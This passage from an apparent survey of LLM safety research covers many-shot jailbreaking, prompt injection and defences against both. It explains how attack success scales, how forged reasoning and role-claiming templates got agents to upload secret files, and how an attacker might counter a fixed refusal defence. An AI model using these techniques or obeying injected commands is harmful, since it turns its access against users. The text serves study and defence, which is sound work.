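|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 16 | 81 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 256 | 1,296 | 65,536 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 4,096 | 20,736 | about 16.8 million |

Raising the intercept multiplies the required number of shots by five in every row. Halving the slope squares that number, which soon puts the attack beyond any existing context window. With a slope of zero, further examples would have no effect. Raising K would also limit the attack, because K caps the probability it can reach.

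In a model with a small context window, a higher intercept may be enough protection. But attackers can lower it. If a second jailbreak brings C back from 3 to 2, the required number of shots drops by a factor of five again, so Anil and colleagues doubt that defences that don't change the slope will last.

### The link with ordinary in-context learning

The same law described the results of the six harmless benchmarks that Anil and colleagues ran on the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, a defence that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from examples might also make it worse at learning a user's labelling scheme or house style.

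Two similar curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many unrelated processes follow power laws. To show how one could arise in a transformer, the researchers worked through a simplified model. In it, the network first condenses each shot i into a list of numbers vᵢ, and one attention step then takes their average:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The average of a random sample of shots differs from the long-run average v by an error whose variance shrinks as 1/n. The rest of the network turns hₙ into a probability of success, f(hₙ). If f is smooth, positive and negative errors nearly cancel, and what remains is proportional to the variance:

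average success ≈ f(v) + B/n

B is a constant that depends on how much the shots vary and on the curvature of f. The gap to the final success rate therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1. In real models the exponent varies with the task and model size, so the calculation shows only that averaging over examples can produce this kind of curve.

Research on the internals of language models gives some further support for the link. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites 2024 work in which the influence of false or harmful examples emerged late in the network's computation and was associated with attention heads (individual attention steps within a layer) that copy misleading text from the context.

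If the link holds, models that learn better from examples should also be easier to attack. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Attacks on the larger models needed fewer shots, and the curves for those models were steeper. This would mean that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, but the pattern may not be general. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, results on two ordinary tasks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, fitted a formula in which the slope was the same at every size and only the constant term changed.

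### Examples or length

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, so the attack's success could come from the number of examples or from the length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two by filling 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests and repeated each test five times with the examples in a different order. Success depended mainly on the total length rather than the number of examples.

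The content of the examples also mattered surprisingly little. No topic was consistently more effective, and a varied set of examples did no better than a narrow one. The Llama models complied at least as often after harmless questions and answers as after harmful ones, and meaningless filler text worked too. In most of the tests, success rose to a first peak at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as a power law implies.

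These results are a problem for the evidence account. A safe assistant and an unsafe one would both answer a question about cooking pasta, so the answer should provide little evidence for either. The model in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* even treats harmless examples as evidence against the harmful mode, which would weaken the attack.

However, most of Kim and colleagues' tests placed a malicious instruction before the examples. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly behaved safely until the context was nearly full. The long text may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the malicious instruction without itself teaching them to behave unsafely. That would still be a safety failure caused by the context, but through a different mechanism from the one Anil and colleagues studied.

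The models' earlier training also matters. Meta had reported training its Llama 3.1 models to resist many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before instruction training, it complied more after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the evidence account predicts. Instruction training made it more resistant to the harmful examples but more vulnerable to the harmless ones. Training may therefore have removed much of the effect of harmful content in these models and left an effect of length.

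Length alone cannot explain the results for Claude 2.0, because prompts full of discriminatory answers failed to produce answers about deception, while varied prompts with the same number of examples succeeded. Kim and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Anil and colleagues over variety may come from the examples, since Kim and colleagues used public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Running both sets of examples on the same models would test this, but nobody has done so. For now, it seems most plausible that examples and length each weaken refusals, in proportions that depend on the model and its training.

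### Why training raised the intercept and left the slope

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during the ordinary post-training of their models. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became much less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced the slope. They checked whether reinforcement learning had merely made the model's probabilities more extreme, but correcting for this removed only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

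They then trained against the attack directly. For supervised learning, they built prompts with one to ten examples, whose questions and answers could each be harmful or harmless, and always paired the prompts with a harmless final answer. They trained on about a billion tokens and tested with up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, so that training penalised harmful replies to the attack. In both cases the intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Devoting as much as half of the reinforcement learning prompts to the attack made no real difference, and K did not shift significantly either.

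One explanation, based on the evidence account, is that training lowers the prior of the unwanted persona without changing how much each example counts as evidence for it. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' experiments on small networks.

Another possible reason the slope stayed the same is that the targeted training put little pressure on it to change. A model can give harmless answers to every prompt of up to ten shots with only a higher intercept. It can still learn from harmful examples, so a longer prompt can make up for the higher intercept.

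The curves for harmless answers fit both explanations. After enough supervised training, their slope fell to about zero. Examples of good behaviour no longer made such behaviour more likely, because the model already gave harmless answers by default. Harmful answers were still rare, and examples could still make them more likely.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations that included many-shot attacks, each ending in a refusal or a polite answer. The attacks contained 8 to 65 examples. Half the attacks used the model's real role tags, and the other half used invented labels inside the user's message. The invented labels reflect a second defence, input sanitisation, in which software deletes real role tags from user input, so attackers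 have to invent substitutes.

On one set of harmful requests, the original model gave inappropriate answers about 45% of the time after 48 shots. Fine-tuning reduced this to 2%. Insults fell from about 97% to between 0% and 3%, depending on which of two language models graded the responses. Sanitisation without fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model still insulted users in more than half of the tests. Fine-tuning also flattened the curves, and the downward slope disappeared on three of the four datasets.

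Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the training did not generalise beyond the kinds of attack it contained. The gap between training and test lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested no more than 48 shots after training on attacks of similar length. Their flat curves may only mean that the model had learned to resist prompts of the lengths it had seen.

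On the remaining dataset, the curve still sloped downwards after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's window to be 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on up to 128,000 tokens, so 32,000 tokens is well within the range an attacker can use.

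The side effects were small, which is encouraging because if many-shot jailbreaking and in-context learning share a mechanism, resisting the first would be expected to impair the second considerably. The fine-tuned model learned a number puzzle from up to 64 examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. In long, ordinary conversations, however, graders comparing replies preferred the original model's, by 53% to about 20% on one dataset. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Its training data had included number puzzles to protect in-context learning, so harder skills may have suffered.

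Ackerman and Panickssery also tried a stronger method, which trained the model to predict both its own refusals and the fake assistant's harmful replies. They hoped this would sharpen the distinction between the two speakers. They abandoned the method, even though it made the curves much flatter, because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour.

### Defences that add text to the prompt

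Software can also change a prompt before it reaches the model. Anil and colleagues tested two ways to do this with Claude 2.0. The first, in-context defence, put 20 examples of refusals before an attack containing 205 harmful examples. The attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. The second put a warning before the attack and a reminder after the final question, telling the model it was free to refuse. This cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

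The warning might make a model refuse legitimate questions about medicine or security, or distract it in long tasks. The researchers left measuring both the safety benefit and any loss of usefulness to future work. They also did not report attacks designed to counteract the warning.

Chen and colleagues, whose account of in-context learning as temporary training appears in the previous section, tested a similar defence in 2026. After the user's question in every prompt, they added the same single exchange, in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. On HarmBench, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They label these results as 32-shot attacks, but in their test of longer prompts, the same undefended rates appear at 64 shots for Llama and 256 for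 Qwen. With the defence, the success rate was at most 4.2% for every model in that test, from 32 to 256 shots.

| Defence | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals before the attack | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% | Anil and colleagues |
| Warnings before and after | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% | Anil and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | about 45% | 2% | Ackerman and Panickssery |
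| 10 refusals in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| 1 refusal after the question | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | Chen and colleagues |

The rows come from tests with different requests, graders and numbers of shots, so only the change within each row is informative.

Chen and colleagues explain their result by arguing that safety training has taught the model to treat many different harmful requests in the same way, so a single refusal has a large, concentrated effect. But the refusal's position mattered far more than this explanation suggests. The jailbreak's success rate was 58.0% when they put the same exchange at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when they put it in the middle. The effective warning for Claude 2.0 also included text after the question.

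This counts against the simplest form of the evidence account, in which the order of the examples makes no difference. It fits a model that gives recent text more weight, as the coin-flip experiments suggested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, though, because adding an exchange at the end means the target question is no longer the last one in the prompt. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the model returns to it, so some of the apparent refusals might be replies to the wrong question.

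Tests of ordinary use suggest that this problem is uncommon. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and it would probably have fallen much further if the model often lost track of the question. Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one benchmark and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen's rate doubled on the second benchmark, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each reply. By comparison, when a different defence retrained the Llama model, many-shot attacks still succeeded 25% of the time, and unnecessary refusals on the first benchmark rose to 28%.

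A harder test would use an attacker who knows the defence. The appended exchange is public and always the same, so an attacker could write examples in which the assistant refuses that particular request and then answers the real one. Chen and colleagues did not test such attacks and list adaptive attackers among the topics for future work.

### Evidence on newer models

Commercial models resisted the standard attack better than the small open ones, even without an added defence. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of HarmBench requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 complied with 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. In the 2024 study, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% at 128 shots. The lower rates suggest progress, but the two studies used different graders and examples.

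A low rate also does not show that the model itself has learned to resist, because commercial services often run separate safety filters. Kim and colleagues left most of these services out of their experiments for that reason. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the four experimental studies behind this section's numbers tested a model released in 2026. Their results therefore cannot show how well current systems withstand a context filled with hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples.

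Resistance to many-shot prompts may not extend to other attacks that work through the context. Under the many-shot attack, GPT-4o complied with only 10.1% of the requests in AdvBench, another public collection. It complied with all of them when the attacker began with harmless questions and escalated over several turns.

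## Prompt injection: how a model judges who is speaking

Prompt injection gets a model to obey text from a source with little authority as if it came from a source with more. Many-shot jailbreaking requires an attacker who can write most of the prompt, but a prompt injection can come from someone who has never used the model and only wrote, for example, a web page that the model reads.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

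*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injection into the usual two kinds, direct and indirect. In direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's prompt, where it might imitate a message from the operator. In indirect prompt injection, it is in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. The indirect kind is more dangerous for agents, because they read a lot of outside text and have tools to act on it, and the victim is often the user.

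A jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal, but an injection may contain an ordinary request, such as to forward an email, that would be fine if it came from the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection here, because the only thing wrong with the request is who makes it. The two categories overlap when a user fakes a system message to get a forbidden answer. Ye and colleagues also count the faked dialogue histories of many-shot jailbreaking as injections, because they present the attacker's text as the assistant's, but they exclude jailbreaks that involve no impersonation.

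Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a museum's web page. The page contains the opening hours, a request that visitors leave large bags in the lockers, and an instruction for any assistant summarising the page to end by recommending the café. The user's request reaches the model under a user tag and the page under a tool tag. A good summary gives the hours and the rule about bags, and might mention that the page includes an instruction to promote the café. If the summary ends by recommending the café, the injection has worked, and the user will probably take the recommendation for the assistant's own opinion. The same mistake could leak a password if the page contained a different instruction and the assistant could send files.

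The rule about bags is also an instruction, and it belongs in the summary, so the assistant cannot delete every command it finds in a page. Sometimes it should carry one out. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a tool result with an instruction to supply a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that the user has told to complete a booking needs to follow that instruction. The model therefore has to work out where a piece of text came from and which of that source's instructions the user's request allows it to follow.

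### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that makes this kind of mistake is called a confused deputy, because someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority for them. The programmer Norm Hardy used the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that also held the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. An assistant with access to a user's mailbox is in much the same position when it reads a stranger's web page.

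The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that users could make applications built on GPT-3 abandon their instructions by typing new ones. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were part of the program's command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives its instructions and data in one stream of tokens.

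These early attacks were direct. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in retrieved content could compromise real applications. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) summarises that work and argues that the system's inability to keep a stable ranking of authority among its sources matters more than the individual exploits that reveal it.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

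A model could resist an injection in two ways, according to Ye and colleagues. With role perception, it identifies the museum's page as tool output, so a command in the page has no authority however the attacker words it. With attack memorisation, it recognises the command because it resembles attacks from training. Memorisation can look just as good on a benchmark, but it may fail when an attacker tries a new wording. ("Perception" here means only that the model's internal state encodes the source of the text. It implies nothing about experience.)

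Ye and colleagues suspect that current models rely on memorisation. They cite 2025 work in which human attackers and adaptive methods, which revise an attack until it works, had success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. But behaviour alone can't show why an attack worked. A model that obeys a web page may have mistaken the text for the user's, or it may have encoded the source correctly and obeyed anyway.

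### How a role probe works

To separate these possibilities, Ye and colleagues examined the models' activations with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a token, here its role, from the activations at that token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for the probe because tags and style always go together. Text in user tags also sounds like questions and requests, so a probe could score well by detecting questions rather than the tags.

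The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles in turn, which gave 1,250 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. The words are identical in all five versions, so only the tags can account for a difference in the activations. In some chat formats the assistant's answer comes after a block of reasoning and so appears later in the text. The researchers added random filler to the other versions to keep position from giving the role away. They then discarded the activations at the tags themselves and fitted a probe to the rest:

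P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, r is a role, and the sum runs over all the roles k. The probe learns the weights w and the constants b, and gives a probability for each role at every token. Ye and colleagues call these probabilities CoTness (for chain of thought, the model's own reasoning), Userness and so on. This section calls CoTness the "reasoning score" and Userness the "user score".

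They first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, produced with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The conversation contained two user questions and the model's reasoning and answers. They scored it with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

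| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The middle column is surprising because the probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it still identified the roles without them. Text that sounds like reasoning must therefore change the activations in much the same way as a reasoning tag does. In the last column, which corresponds to an attacker's forgery, the reasoning kept its score of 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

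Beyond the single chat about tomatoes, a larger test used 200 conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. With the correct tags, the users' messages had user scores of 84% to nearly 100%. When the researchers moved the messages into tool tags, as in an indirect injection, the user scores fell only to between 76% and 88%, and the tool scores stayed below 20%. The change affected the assistant's answers even less.

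The tags did lower the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points, and the probes could not have been trained if tags left no trace in the activations. Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, a stronger claim than these results support. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) summarised the paper more accurately in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*: models learn to recognise both the tags and the style of text in each role.

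### Why style might outweigh a tag

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" to describe how text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. The evidence account of many-shot jailbreaking suggests how this could happen. If a model infers who is speaking from everything in the context, it treats a role tag as one piece of evidence, along with every word written in that role's characteristic style.

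Suppose that the user and a web page are at first equally likely to be the source of a command, that a tool tag makes the page 20 times as likely as the user, and that each word of the command then multiplies the odds in favor of the user by 1.5. The probability that the user is speaking is about 28% after five words and about 74% after ten. A model that had learned to treat the tag as conclusive would not mistake the page for the user. But ordinary conversations probably do little to teach this, because the tag and the style nearly always indicate the same source.

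One of the paper's measurements is consistent with this. When text in a user message imitates the model's reasoning, the text's reasoning score starts low and rises through the passage. Ye and colleagues suggest that the same build-up might help explain many-shot jailbreaking, though they did not test this.

### Removing the style

The probes show how the models represent text, but not whether those representations affect what the models do. To test that, Ye and colleagues used an attack they call CoT Forgery, which inserts text that imitates the model's own reasoning into a user message or a web page.

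Without imitation reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Adding it raised the average to about 60%. The rate with imitation reasoning was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. A plain injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding imitation reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%.

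The quality of the argument made little difference. Fake reasoning succeeded 63% of the time when it gave plausible grounds for complying and 60% of the time when the grounds were absurd. A model that treated the text as someone else's argument should have rejected the absurd version more often.

For the causal test, another language model rewrote each piece of fake reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The attack's success rate dropped sharply on every model. The paper reports a fall from 61% to 10% and describes the result as consistent across models, but elsewhere it gives the same two figures for gpt-oss-20b alone. They are more likely to be averages, since gpt-oss-20b complied more than 80% of the time in the main experiment and the average fall was 51 points.

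Inside gpt-oss-20b, the rewriting reduced the average reasoning score of the fake text from 79% to 29%. The original version had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. Four partial rewrites, each removing only some features of the style, produced intermediate scores and success rates. When the researchers sorted all 626 attempts by reasoning score, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

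This is good evidence that style affects compliance, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing the role the model assigns to the text, because a rewrite changes many things at once. Rewriting the text as ordinary prose might also make it less forceful, or less like what the model usually produces just before it complies.

### A thousand agent trials

A second experiment avoids some of this difficulty by keeping the command fixed. Ye and colleagues wrote one command to upload a file and 212 templates to put around it. Some templates attributed the command to a particular role, some imitated the formats of other chat systems, and some gave no sign of a role. They ran gpt-oss-20b as an agent 1,000 times, each time with the command hidden in one of ten Wikipedia articles inside a random template, and measured the user score of the words of the command.

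The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The probe measures the score before the model starts its reply, so the score cannot be a result of the decision to comply. The weights and the command were the same in every trial. Only the surrounding text changed how often the agent gave away the file, as expected in a conditioning failure.

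Merely claiming a role in plain words was often enough to change the score. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total, but they filled all of the top 5% by user score. To check that these were not just better attacks for some other reason, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that included the declared role:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × (user score) + (adjustment for declared role)

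The adjustment is 0.84 for templates that claim the user role, −0.64 for those that claim the tool role, and zero for those that claim the assistant role. For assistant templates, the fitted chance of success is about 10% at a user score of 0 and about 70% at a score of 0.5. So the score predicts success even among templates that claim the same role.

The adjustments are also evidence against the simplest version of the theory. At the same user score, the odds of success are about 4.4 times as high for a template that declares the user as for one that declares a tool. If the declaration worked only by changing the perceived role, and the probe measured that role perfectly, the adjustments would be close to zero. So either the probe is an imperfect measure, which is likely, or the declaration also works in some other way. The experiment was narrow, covering one fairly small model, one command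 and ten pages.

### Is the role score a cause or a symptom?

Owain Mogford, whose job is to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, repeated part of the study on a single consumer graphics card and published the results on the forum LessWrong. He used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests. The main effects were in the same direction as in the original study, but not always the same size. He then asked whether the role score is part of what makes the model comply or only correlates with compliance.

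Mogford first tried activation steering along the probe's own direction. This changed the reasoning score but hardly changed behaviour. With the score at about 0.93 in both cases, the plain version of the attack succeeded 25% of the time and the styled version 75%. As a control, he also steered along a direction chosen specifically to separate compliance from refusal, and this barely affected behaviour either. His method may therefore have been too weak to detect any cause, so these results do not settle whether the score affects behaviour.

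Next he tried activation patching, which replaces the activations in one run with those from the same positions in another. Putting the plain version's activations into a run with the styled version cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size cut it by as much. Mogford concluded that neither method could settle the question. He leans towards the thermometer explanation, partly because about 95% of the difference between the styled and plain activations lay outside the directions the probe reads, and partly because the score no longer predicted success when he compared only attacks in the same style.

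One of the paper's authors replied that the team had also failed to get robust results from steering, and agreed that the probe's direction measures the model's role feature but does not control it. He wrote that the paper claims role confusion causes injections to succeed, and that it supports this with an instrumental-variable argument, as used in economics. The researchers assigned the templates at random and held the command constant. A hidden third factor that explained the result would have to vary with real role tags on identical text, respond to false declarations of a role, and influence compliance. He argued that anything meeting these conditions is either the perceived role or part of it.

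The argument depends on how broadly "role" is defined. A user tag identifies the speaker and also marks the text as a request to act on. A template might strengthen only the second signal, so that the model encodes the command as coming from the web page but still as something it should do. The author would presumably count the second signal as part of the role. But this failure would differ from mistaking the page for the user, and training a model to recognise sources more accurately might not fix it. He also conceded that the experiment with rewritten reasoning leaves more room for a third factor than the one with templates.

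A negative result from a linear probe is no more conclusive than a positive one. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text under different role labels and recorded whether it corrected an error. The labels slightly shifted the model's final-layer representation, but a linear probe trained on it predicted the corrections no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The probe covered only 30 tasks and one layer, so it could easily have missed a signal elsewhere in the network.

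### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

The main alternative to the role confusion explanation is that models detect where text comes from, or at least that it is suspicious, but still give it too much authority. Dong and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence for this. They trained linear probes on eight open models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from their training data.

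The models often failed to act on this information. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, analysed 634 turns in which the probe detected an injection in the input to Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model's reasoning explicitly recognised the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk.

A model's activations might register that something suspicious is in the context and still represent the injected command as the user's. However, Dong and colleagues also measured how far several models agreed with various descriptions of their situation. For Qwen3-8B, the description that best matched the probe was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. That description is close to correct about the source, yet the attacks frequently succeeded against this model.

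*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) presented the same command as either an instruction or data, and separately varied whether it appeared in quotation marks. A probe trained on one pairing of role and format still distinguished instructions from data when the pairing was reversed, with an AUROC of up to 0.924. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that models showed a stronger internal signal of conflict when system and user instructions disagreed than when social cues such as authority or consensus did, but they resolved only the social conflicts consistently.

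Training might explain why a model would trust a source it has identified correctly. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that tool results, such as the output of a calculation, are usually more reliable than the user or the model's own memory. A model that learns to rely on tool results for facts may also come to follow instructions that appear in them.

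Gupta and Tembey compared several internal signals in Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs, and calculated how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless inputs. Their role probe measured how much the untrusted text resembled a system message, so it adapts the method of Ye and colleagues rather than strictly replicating it.

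| Signal (AUROC) | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PIShield, another probe for injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

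The role probe separated successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, as role confusion predicts, but the difference was small on Gemma, and the attention signal did better on both. The two probes in the last two rows both learned to detect that an injection is present, yet one responds more strongly to attacks that succeed and the other to attacks that fail. This is a reason for caution about probes in general, and neither of these two can safely be treated as a readout of the information the model holds.

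The set of attacks may also favour the role probe. Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These variants made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and their wording alone could raise the role score.

Tags appear to affect behaviour more than the role probes would lead one to expect. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the same field, and varied only how the instructions arrived. When an operator's instruction came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of decided cases if it had the real developer tag, which marks operator instructions in OpenAI's format. When the same instruction came as labelled text in a user message,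 the models followed it in only 54% to 63% of decided cases.

Ye and colleagues had found almost no such effect inside gpt-oss-20b. In their test, the system score depended on position. Untagged text at the start of the context scored nearly 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored 5%. The two studies used different kinds of message, so the comparison is loose. But if a real tag changes what the model does at a point where the probe barely detects it, the model must encode some information about the source that the probe misses.

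Each explanation may cover only some cases. Role confusion explains the effect of style well when the words of the command stay the same, while the rival view better explains models that describe an attack in their reasoning and then comply. A direct test would apply both kinds of probe to the same successful attacks and count how often the activations represent the wrong role, and how often they represent the right role along with a decision to obey.

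### Closed models

That test needs access to a model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for closed models, so Ye and colleagues could attack o4-mini and the GPT-5 models but not probe them. They found that removing the reasoning style sharply reduced the attack's success on all of these models, so the attack's dependence on style extends beyond open models. That the closed models also mistook the text for their own reasoning is an inference from the open ones.

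The closed models in the study date from 2025. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to detect this particular attack, so if it succeeds less often on a newer system, that would not show that the system identifies sources any better. The role probes have covered only models of at most 120 billion parameters, but probing larger ones is feasible. Dong and colleagues have already probed Kimi-K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for signs of injection.

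## Defences against prompt injection

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training the model to prioritise instructions according to their source, by encoding each token's source in the model's computations, or by restricting the surrounding software so that untrusted text cannot determine an agent's actions. These defences make different assumptions, which are easiest to compare on a single task.

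Suppose a mail assistant can read and send email, and its user asks it to accept the meeting time that a colleague, Bob, suggested in his latest message. Someone has taken over Bob's account, and the message contains both a suggested time of ten o'clock and an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant should accept the meeting without forwarding anything.

### Training the model to rank its sources

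In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not sell a car for a dollar. Instructions unrelated to the assistant's job also count as conflicts.

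To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to satisfy all of them. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In the mail example, the assistant would reply as if Bob's message contained only the meeting time.

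This training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a browser. General abilities barely changed. However, the model refused or ignored harmless requests more often on two tests designed to provoke this, one with questions about its system message and one with harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

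In "The Instruction Hierarchy", Wallace and colleagues trained a model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. This helps protect a user's inbox from injected instructions, but it would also stop an agent from entering a confirmation code when a booking site asks for one. They expected powerful attacks to still work.

A successor from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, adds a level for the developer's instructions and defines the ranking more exactly. Start with B, the set of all possible responses. For each role, from the highest rank to the lowest, let C be the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. Then update B as follows:

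B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and stays the same if they do not.

Read literally, this rule doesn't protect the inbox. The user asked for a reply to Bob, and a response that sends the reply and also forwards the inbox follows both the user's instruction and the email's. The email's instruction therefore takes effect unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. The 2024 version avoids this by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts, but then the model has to judge which instructions are related.

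Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model wrote the attacks, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Some tasks rewarded the model for answering harmless requests made to look forbidden. Without those tasks, a measure of helpfulness fell from 77% to 61%.

The trained model followed the ranking 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. On an internal set of injections, some of which were designed to make an agent send malicious emails, its score rose from 44% to 100%. Its science and mathematics scores did not fall. In ordinary chat, however, graders preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a separate measure of user preference also fell.

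*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a finer ranking, with five levels, and treats violations of the highest levels as the most serious. All of these methods rely on the model applying the ranking to attacks unlike those in its training.

### Marking the source of every token

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request as in an email the model reads. Only the role tags mark the difference, and the text's style can influence the model more than the tags do. A source-marking design attaches the source to each token in a form that an attacker cannot change by writing differently.

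Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, do this by rotating embeddings. Their method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(u, v) → (−v, u)

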